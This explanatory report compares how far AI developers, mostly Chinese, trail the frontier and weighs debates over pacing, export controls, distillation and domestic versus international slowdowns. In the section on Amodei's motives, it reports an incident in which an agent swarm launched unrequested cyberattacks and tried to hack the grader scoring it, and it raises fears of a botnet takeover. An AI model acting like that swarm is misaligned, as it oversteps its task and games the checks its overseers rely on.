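# AI developers behind the frontier: their effect on racing, coordination and international governance

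## Which developers trail the frontier, and by how much

As of late 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the most capable general-purpose AI models. The much larger group behind them includes Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, the American companies Meta and Amazon, Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada, and developers in South Korea, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and India. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts dozens of companies with competitive models in China alone, including the food-delivery firm Meituan.

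Most proposals for governing advanced AI concentrate on the leading developers, because new dangers tend to appear in their models first. Trailing developers matter because they affect the leaders' choices. A leader that holds a model back for two months of safety testing takes a real commercial risk if a rival is two months behind, but hardly any if the nearest rival is two years behind. The size of the gap matters in the same way to governments considering an agreed slowdown. Careful estimates of it range from six weeks to eight months, even for models released within three months of each other.

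### Terms

The *frontier* is the highest level of general capability that any AI model has reached at a given date. A *leading developer* is a company whose best model is at or very near the frontier. A *trailing developer* trains its own general-purpose models, but its best one is behind the frontier. A firm that only builds products on other companies' models is neither. The *lag* is the time between a leading developer reaching a level of capability and a trailing developer matching it. Companies can move between these groups. In July 2025, Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored level with OpenAI's o3 in the tables of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In November 2026, Gul described the frontier as largely a contest among three companies, which did not include xAI.

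In *race dynamics*, each developer speeds up or spends less on safety because rivals might get ahead. *Pacing* is a policy of slowing the growth of frontier capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. Many developers publish a *safety framework*, which sets out the tests and safeguards that different capabilities require.

An *open-weight* model's trained parameters are public, so anyone can run and alter it and nobody can recall it. A *closed* model's parameters stay with its developer, and others can use it only through that developer's service or licensees. (Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code, which few of the strongest models do.) The categories "open" and "behind" overlap heavily, but they aren't the same. Alibaba keeps its Qwen3-Max model closed, and OpenAI and Google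 both publish the weights of some smaller models. People often equate the two categories because most of the best-known trailing models are open-weight.

Scarce compute lengthens a developer's lag behind the frontier, and distillation can shorten it. *Compute* is the processing power needed to train and run AI models, and the chips that supply it. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

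### How to measure a lag

Capability has no natural unit, so anyone who wants to express a gap in months first needs a scale that covers both old and new models. The usual choice is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, which combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one number. It borrows a method from school testing called item response theory. Each model has one unknown capability $C$. Each benchmark has a difficulty $D$, the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope $a$, which describes how sharply scores rise around that point. The predicted score is

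$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

and a statistical fit picks the values of $C$, $D$ and $a$ that best reproduce all the scores on record. Because the fit estimates difficulty as well as capability, two models can share a scale without having taken the same tests. Epoch pins the scale down by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

A trailing model's lag is the time between the date a leading model first reached its score and its own release. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI scores it at 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released on 13 November 2025, fell short of that score at 149.7. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five days later, was the first to reach it, at 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore 153 days, or five months, behind.

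The five-month estimate is less exact than it looks. Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3. A score at the bottom of that range would match GPT-5 and mean a lag of more than eight months, while a score at the top would have put Kimi K2.6 ahead of every model on the market. The real uncertainty about the lag is probably much smaller, because models with similar scores have intervals skewed upwards by about the same amount. This suggests that much of the error is shared and cancels out when the models are compared.

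Scores also rise in jumps as new models are released, so small differences in score can change the lag this rule gives. In April 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max preview scored 150.2. GLM-5.1 counts as eight months behind because it falls just below GPT-5's score of 150, while the Qwen model falls just above it, so it is matched to a later model and counts as at least a month and a half closer. An alternative is to fit a smooth trend through each country's best models and measure the horizontal distance between the curves. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 prefers this method in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), but acknowledges that it can hide a real break in the trend.

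These estimates all measure how old a leading model was when a trailing developer matched it. The time that developer will need to match today's best model has to be forecast, and it can be much longer.

### The estimates, and why they differ

On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with Epoch AI putting the gap between four and 14 months over that period. For open-weight models since January 2026, Epoch AI estimates an average lag of four months, or 8 ECI points, up from three months and 7 points in an earlier version of the estimate.

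The seven-month and four-month estimates conflict less than they seem to. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese, so both figures mostly describe the same few companies. They differ mainly because they cover different periods. An average that starts in 2023 includes some very wide gaps. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, matches models by their score on a different index and finds that DeepSeek V3 was 9.8 months behind when it came out in December 2024.

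Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, trailed the frontier range from about two months to eight. Differences in period cannot explain this spread, because the estimates all concern the same model. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its technical report, V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. Using the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, yaroslavvb estimates a similar lag of 2.2 months. The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, which its parent agency, NIST, now lists as CAISSI), found a longer lag. CAISI (2026) found that V4 performed similarly to GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

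Most of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On public mathematics and science benchmarks, V4 was close behind GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison. It scored 97% against GPT-5.5's 100% on a set of competition problems, and 90% against 96% on graduate-level science questions. The gap was much larger on tests that no developer could easily have prepared for. V4 scored 44% against 78% on PortBench, a private benchmark in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, and 46% against 79% on a non-public set of abstract puzzles. On CAISI's combined scale, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task, GPT-5.5 scores 1,260 and V4 scores 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are roughly fourteen times V4's.

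CAISI's weighting is debatable. It counted five domains equally, although two of them, cyber operations and abstract reasoning, have only one benchmark each in its results table, and V4 is weak in both. Giving more weight to mathematics would shorten the lag. But CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which a developer deciding what to print in its own report doesn't have to do. For general capability, the eight-month estimate seems to me a useful corrective to overly neat comparisons, and two months is too short.

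 The eight-month figure is the better guide to general capability, and the two-month figure to how V4 performs on popular public tests.

Later tests give somewhat shorter lags. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates that model, released in June 2026, as level overall with GPT-5.2, released the previous December. That is a lag of about six months, but in cyber capability the lag is only four. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro perform like closed models released four to seven months before them, whereas the lag was six to ten months through most of 2025.

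### Kimi K3 and its successor

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The company's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open-weight model at the time. Axios reacted with the headline *China just erased America's AI lead*.

Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On the firm's private benchmark of office work, where models produce spreadsheets and presentations from thousands of input files, Kimi K3 came second to Claude Fable 5, with a rating of 1,543 against 1,574. It also beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest American models, in a test of front-end web coding. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the frontier on the Intelligence Index.

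However, Kimi K3 trailed on harder mathematics and on hacking. Early results on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, put it behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two hacking tests. The first gave models 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and asked them to build working exploits. The most capable models achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target, in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 achieved it in none. The second test simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Still, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts,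 which only a few closed models had done before.

Using the scores available in the first days, scaling01 estimated Kimi K3's ECI at 155.5, which gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, or about six months by the trend-line method. Before those scores came in, scaling01 had predicted an ECI of 158.3 from the Intelligence Index alone. The error margins cover both numbers, but the shortfall of nearly three points fits the pattern of DeepSeek V4, which was strong on popular tests of useful work but weaker on a broader mix.

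The most recent figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026). They use another Artificial Analysis scale, the Progress Index, which keeps scores comparable over time. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323, which Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

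These numbers depend on the end date used. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the other 29 days passed before Raschka wrote. Moonshot had unveiled the model in late October, so a count that ended at the announcement would be shorter still. The lag at release is fairer for comparing developers, while a count that continues after release measures how old the best freely available capability is on a given day.

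Whether the gap is closing depends on how it is measured. The lags at release that Raschka measured show no steady trend, at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. In the British cyber figures, the gap narrowed. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Intelligence Index in late 2027, but the same method did not project this on the ECI. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, raises the possibility of a gap of up to nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect.

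### The other trailing developers

There is less evidence about developers outside China. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 on the ECI in April 2026, a level that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached two months earlier. That put Meta well ahead of any Chinese developer in Epoch AI's table at the time. But *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in October the Moonshot model passed Meta's newer Muse Wonder on a different measure, the Intelligence Index.

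Mistral's most recent score in Epoch AI's older table is for Medium 3, from May 2025. It scored 134.9, close to the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released six and a half months earlier. The score is a poor guide to Mistral's current position because the estimate is imprecise, with an interval that extends below the score of the original GPT-4 from March 2023, and because Mistral has since released newer models.

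| Developer | Model and release | Score | Lag at release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 337, Progress Index | 2.1 months | Raschka |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 155.5, ECI (preliminary) | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Level with GPT-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek (China) | V4 Pro, April 2026 | 800, CAISI scale | 8 months | CAISI |
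| Meta (United States) | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 155.1, ECI | 2 months | Epoch AI |
| Amazon (United States) | Ergo, December 2026 | 323, Progress Index | 5.7 months | Raschka |
| Mistral (France) | Medium 3, May 2025 | 134.9, ECI | About 6.5 months | Epoch AI |

The three scales are not interchangeable, and the months in one row compare only roughly with those in another.

Cohere and the developers in South Korea, Japan, the Emirates and India work in what diplomats call *middle powers*, meaning states other than the United States and China with enough wealth, technology or diplomatic weight to affect AI governance. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the highest score of any open-weight model on the Progress Index, so any open-weight model from a middle power scores lower and was at least three months behind the frontier on 3 December. It is hard to say how much further behind these models were, because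 CAISI's trend charts cover only American and Chinese models, and scaling01 also leaves out Europe on the view that it has not seriously tried to compete.

### What the months leave out

All these lags are measured from the date a leading developer *released* a model, but leading developers have stronger models in house. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of it from 24 February 2026. The company announced it on 7 April, for selected organisations only, and the general public got a model of similar strength, Fable 5, on 9 June. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 57% on the browser-exploit benchmark and 80% on PortBench, while Opus 4.8, which was publicly available in the meantime, scored 38% and 61%.

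The measured lag depends heavily on the starting date. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores above Fable 5 on the Progress Index, came out just under five months after Fable 5 and more than eight months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. Trailing developers presumably have unreleased models too, which would offset some of this difference. The part of the lead hidden in unreleased models also varies over time. In July, scaling01 argued that Kimi K3 looked so close partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had finished successors they hadn't released, and Fable 5.1 followed at the start of September.

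The same case provides a rough check on forecasts. scaling01 expected Moonshot to match Mythos Preview in late December 2026, with a 90% interval starting on 7 November. If Fable 5 can stand in for Mythos Preview, Moonshot reached that level three days before the interval began, though on an index that has tended to overstate its models' capabilities. That was about seven months after Mythos Preview was announced, whereas the backward-looking lag for Kimi K3 had been about five months.

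Models also score better on benchmarks that test what their developers trained them for. Of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for Kimi K3, scaling01 counts 24 that test vision or work as an agent, and none that test long documents, cyber operations, biology or chemistry. The Intelligence Index has a more limited form of the same problem, with 58% of its weight on agent tasks and short coding problems. Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as falling between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that CAISI had written. The scores also don't reflect the time and money needed to achieve them. Kimi K3 took nearly an hour per task on the office-work benchmark, and Artificial Analysis found that it cost more to run on that benchmark than Opus 4.8.

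The relevant lag depends on the policy question. Trailing developers do best on the tasks that matter to customers choosing a coding assistant, so the short lags are the ones to use when judging commercial pressure on the leaders. Governments worry most about risks from cyber operations, biology and open-ended research, and the lags are longer for at least cyber operations.

Finally, the capability gap that a month's lag represents depends on how fast the frontier is moving. By scaling01's estimates, Anthropic was gaining 25 ECI points a year in mid-2026 and OpenAI about 14. A developer 8 points behind the frontier would be just under four months behind if the frontier moved at Anthropic's rate, and nearly seven months behind if it moved at OpenAI's. So if leaders accelerate and the lag stays at four months, the capability gap has grown.

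The research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates from METR's data that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. If task length doubles every $T$ months, a lag of $L$ months means the leader can complete tasks $2^{L/T}$ times as long as the follower can. Mozilla uses a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, which gives a ratio of 1.74, so when the leader can manage a 12-hour task, the follower can manage one of about seven hours. With scaling01's doubling time of four months, the same lag gives a ratio of 2.1, and with a doubling time of two months the ratio would be 4.6.

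## The case for preserving a lead, and the case for acting without the rest

American companies are some months ahead of their Chinese rivals, and people who want frontier development to slow down disagree about what this lead makes possible. Some hold that the leaders can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, so governments should protect the lead and companies should use it for safety work. Others think the leading companies can slow down now, without a treaty, because the developers behind them cannot overtake them.

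Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for preserving a lead in essays dated 12 September and 30 November 2026.

### Why Amodei wants to slow down

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because safety researchers had little to learn from the models of that time. Those models couldn't act coherently in the world, or deceive or hack to any significant degree. He thinks current models would be worth studying during a slowdown. If it gained even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and companies used that time to work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), he believes they could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

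Amodei gives two reasons for his change of mind. Progress has been much faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI models do a growing share of building their successors. Researchers call this *recursive self-improvement*, and Amodei fears it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

His other reason is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, on targets unrelated to their task. By Amodei's account, agents sacrificed themselves so that the group would succeed, and the swarm tried to hack into the "grader", the system that evaluated its performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei acknowledges similar, milder incidents at other companies, including Anthropic. He worries about a more capable swarm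 with the same faults. In his judgement, within six to twelve months one could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Staff at the frontier companies had raised the idea six weeks earlier in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, and Amodei took up the phrase. *America First*, an online essay published soon after the statement, places it in a wider debate about pacing. It accepts many of the signatories' arguments and sees a strong case for building the tools for pacing before anyone needs them, but does not favour an immediate global slowdown.

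### A slowdown no longer than the lead

Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its training processes as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support.
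3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, and with serious attention to verifying compliance.

Coordination among democracies would relieve the pressure that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google put on one another, but not the pressure from developers in China. Amodei therefore argues that companies in democracies can slow only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). If they slow by more, those projects could pull ahead.

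The full argument has these premises:

- Capabilities are growing faster than the work needed to control them, so the leading developers need more time.
- Chinese developers won't slow down merely because American ones do. (Amodei's condition makes no sense without this.)
- A Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger" to the United States and the world. Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if they avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones.
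- Democracies should therefore slow by no more than their lead, unless China slows too.
- Policy can lengthen the lead, which would leave more time for safety work.

The condition follows from simple arithmetic. Measure capability in months of progress at the present pace, and suppose that the leader is $L$ months ahead. The leader slows to a fraction $r$ of its old pace, while the follower continues at a fraction $g$ of the same pace. If $g$ is larger than $r$, the follower draws level after $L/(g-r)$ months. By then the leader has delayed its own progress by

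$$D = L\,\frac{1-r}{g-r}$$

months. If the follower doesn't slow at all, $g$ is 1 and $D$ equals $L$, however sharply the leader brakes. A leader six months ahead can stop completely for six months or run at half speed for a year, and in both cases it gains six months. Those figures use up the whole lead, so anyone who wants to stay ahead has to settle for less.

Six months is a realistic estimate of the American lead over China. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports Amodei's remark that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead, and most estimates for the Chinese models of 2026 fall below that range or near its lower end. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but by his own estimate the present lead would cover one year at best, so he needs either a longer lead or China's agreement.

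### Lengthening the lead

A leader with a six-month lead that slows to half speed gains six extra months before a follower at full pace catches up. If the follower slows to three-quarters of its old pace, catching up takes two years and the leader gains 12 months. This is why a plan for slowing down also lists ways to slow China.

According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Amodei wants Washington to stop China from buying powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. He also wants tougher action against chip smugglers and against Chinese companies that use foreign data centres remotely. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that such measures, if America carries them out well, would widen its lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years". In his November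 essay, he also backs three bills on chip controls, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

In May, Anthropic explained its reasoning about chips in *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China. The paper describes compute as the one essential ingredient that Chinese developers lack, since they have talented researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data. One analysis that Anthropic cites projects that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce only 4% as much total computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Another estimates that, with tighter restrictions, America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's whole AI sector. Anthropic expects this advantage to compound, because companies also use compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

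Chinese models have still stayed close, and Anthropic blames two leaks, the first of which is hardware. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. This is possible because American export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them.

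The other leak is distillation. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models, and of using the same models as tools in their own research. It wants Congress to make clear that such distillation is illegal, and wants American companies to be able to share intelligence about it with each other and the government. It says chip controls would also help, since effective distillation requires a certain amount of compute.

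Theft of a model's weights would do more damage than either leak, because the thief would have the model's capabilities immediately. Parekh lists restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models among Anthropic's precautions. The company has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems, using its own models to find many of them.

Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months if they close off both illicit compute and distillation. The paper sets out two scenarios for 2028. In one, policymakers have acted, and when an American company makes a major advance, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the other, they have not acted, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Cheap Chinese models running in Huawei and Alibaba data centres then gain a growing share of the world market, especially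 in poorer countries.

Anthropic also argues that a longer lead would itself make AI development safer. It says that in a close race, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models faster and skip prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

The claimed lead almost exactly matches the year or two that Amodei wants for alignment work. But Anthropic doesn't show how it calculates a number of months from its compute figures. A lead of 12 to 24 months would be 1.7 to 3.4 times the average that Epoch AI has measured since 2023. US export controls were in force throughout that period, though with the gaps Anthropic wants to close. The figure is best read as a goal with a plausible means of reaching it.

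Bauschard agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but he doubts that a longer lead would make anyone safer. An overwhelming American advantage could make Beijing think it was running out of time to act. In a 2025 report he cites, FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became durable. Bauschard also questions how a few months' lead in models would turn into military domination. Drones need minerals, factories and supply chains as well as software, and a country can lead in one of these and trail in another.

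China's commerce ministry called the September essay further proof that America is pursuing "technological hegemony", and Chinese commentators pointed to a contradiction. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy observer, said Amodei admits that global pacing would need China's cooperation while asking for measures to hold China back. Anthropic's answer is that safety talks go best when the United States has a large advantage, because the advantage gives it influence. Who is right depends on how the Chinese government would respond to being held back, and neither side offers much evidence about that.

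Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University questioned Anthropic's motives, since it competes with the companies it wants to restrict. That competition is a reason to check Anthropic's figures, but Amodei has also delayed his own company's products.

### How Amodei would spend the lead

In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation with five elements. Companies would have to carry out risk assessments, submit to outside testing and auditing, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and let regulators block the training or deployment of models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities. Parekh notes that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

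The speed limit is the most novel of the five. A company that trains a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen the period substantially. He wants to prevent the extreme case, in which a model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding, and that successor does the same. He doesn't object to AI helping with AI research as such, since Anthropic's models have for years done routine jobs such as writing code to filter data.

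Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of its own. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research to make future models more capable, though safety and security teams can use it. It has also delayed the start of pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January at the earliest, to improve security and alignment. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, and has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. Amodei describes these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

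Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has used the group's model of AI progress to estimate how much time these measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and they rest on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress.

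Lifland estimates that postponing the training run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model behind the estimate understates the delay a little. Research continues while the training run waits, so most of the lost progress is recovered. Amodei considers six weeks a lot in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because the delay may lose Anthropic customers without doing much to postpone dangerous models.

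All these delays fit within a lead of six to twelve months, so Amodei's proposals meet his own condition. Critics object that the delays are far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 kilometres an hour, but he now thinks 85 is closer. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off, so a 14-day wait for each would total 12 weeks.

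Lifland's disagreement with Amodei is more fundamental. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and says little in the November essay about international coordination. Lifland thinks that risk that low would require many years of slowdown. No plausible American lead is that long, so in his view an agreement with China is probably necessary. They disagree mainly about how much extra time alignment needs. Export controls might protect a long enough lead if it needs a year or two, but not if it needs ten.

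Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause in frontier development only if it came with a verifiable global freeze that included China.

### The objection to any slowdown

According to Parekh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft agreed with the September essay within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it. President Trump rejected a slowdown two days later. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that he told journalists that whoever wins with AI wins, and called the people asking for a slowdown a negative force.

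Trump soon went further, claiming that efforts to limit AI are part of a conspiracy and that he is himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). He also said the push for a slowdown benefits China, according to *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026). Leavy (2026) sides with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

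Trump and Amodei agree that America must not fall behind, but they disagree on whether anything justifies giving up some of its lead. For someone who thinks the risks of AI are a hoax, a month of extra testing has no benefit and brings a rival a month closer, so there is no reason to slow down at all. That position is consistent, but it depends on dismissing the risks. Anyone who accepts even part of Amodei's account of the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident has to weigh some danger from haste against the danger of being overtaken, and the answer then depends on how large the lead is.

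Someone who accepts the risks could still oppose using up the lead, on the grounds that nobody can measure it well enough to know how long it is safe to slow down. Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the frontier ranged from two to eight months. A government that relied on the eight-month estimate and slowed by six months would end up four months behind if the two-month estimate were correct.

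The administration's actions have been less absolute than Trump's September remarks. That month it agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded in his November essay. It also produced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which, according to Amodei, advocates embedded evaluators and similar steps across the industry.

### The case for acting without the rest

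David Sacks, an investor who became Trump's adviser on AI in 2025, argues for a domestic accord over an international one. A domestic accord needs the consent of only a handful of companies, all under one government that can check what they do. *America First* describes global coordination as famously hard and slow, and cites the World Trade Organization as an example of how dysfunctional it can become. A treaty between America and China alone would avoid some of these problems but create others, because Chinese leaders have already spoken out against "new historical injustices" in AI.

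*America First* answers Amodei's worry about being overtaken with a claim that Anthropic and others make themselves, that Chinese developers owe much of their progress to American models. If American companies advance the frontier and Chinese companies distil the resulting models, the Chinese companies can keep up but can't easily overtake them. A slowdown by the American companies would then slow everyone, even without a treaty.

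The same arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a share $d$ of the follower's progress depends on the leader's, and falls in proportion when the leader slows. The follower's pace is then $g = (1-d) + dr$, and the delay the leader can afford becomes

$$D = \frac{L}{1-d}$$

If none of the follower's progress depends on the leader, the delay again equals the lead. If half of it does, a six-month lead allows a 12-month delay, the same as with the chip controls in the earlier example. If three-quarters does, the delay is two years. If all of it does, the follower never catches up, and the leader can slow down indefinitely.

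The argument therefore depends on the size of $d$, which nobody has measured well. *America First* calls its own case speculation and proposes estimating what proportion of each foreign release derives from the public capabilities of American models. It also gives reason to doubt that the proportion is near 100%, since Chinese developers invented several techniques that American companies now use, and they stay only months behind with less compute.

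Delaying public releases would hold followers back, because they can distil only from models they can access. *America First* presents this as an advantage, because American companies could slow their releases while continuing to advance internally, and so keep their lead. But delaying releases would not slow recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the company.

Amodei's waiting period has the opposite effect. It restricts how a company uses a new model internally, but doesn't by itself stop the company from selling access to it. Anthropic's pause on general releases is more likely to slow a follower that relies on distillation, although Anthropic adopted it to prevent misuse. A domestic accord meant to slow both leaders and followers would need to delay both internal use and release.

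Lifland also wants the United States to move first, but for a different reason. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing. The length of America's lead would still limit how long it could wait for an agreement.

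### What each view assumes about trailing developers

The case for preserving a lead assumes both that Chinese developers would keep advancing on their own if the leaders slowed, and that the US government can slow them by cutting off chips and access to American models. These assumptions are in tension because the more Chinese progress depends on distillation, the more a crackdown on distillation would achieve, but the less likely Chinese developers are to overtake a leader that slows down. Amodei can hold both assumptions if Chinese progress depends only partly on distillation, but he can't treat distillation as the main reason Chinese models are close and also treat the current lead as a strict limit on how cautious the leaders can be.

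This view also assumes that trailing developers would handle frontier capabilities less carefully than the leaders would, and that having them close behind makes the leaders less careful. If the first assumption is wrong, it would matter less who reached dangerous capabilities first, though Amodei's military worry would remain. If the second is wrong, a longer lead would still give the leaders more room to slow down, but they would have less reason to do so.

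Trump's version holds only if trailing developers would take advantage of any pause, however short, and the months they gained would matter more than whatever the leaders would have learned in that time.

For the leaders to act alone, trailing developers must depend heavily on them and continue to do so after the slowdown begins. But a developer that could no longer copy would have a strong reason to spend more on its own research, which would lower $d$. Without lasting dependence, the slowdown has to be shorter than the lead, which is Amodei's condition.

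Meta and Amazon are American and only months behind the frontier, but both sides write about trailing developers almost as if they were all Chinese. A domestic agreement that covered only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would leave Meta and Amazon free to catch up.

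## The case for including trailing developers, and the case for having more of them

Amodei treats Chinese developers mainly as a limit on how much American companies can slow down, and advocates of a domestic accord mostly leave them out. Two other groups focus on the trailing developers. One thinks restraint will fail unless those developers and their governments take part. The other wants more developers near the frontier because it fears what a few American companies, or the US government, could do without rivals.

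### Why restraint might need everyone

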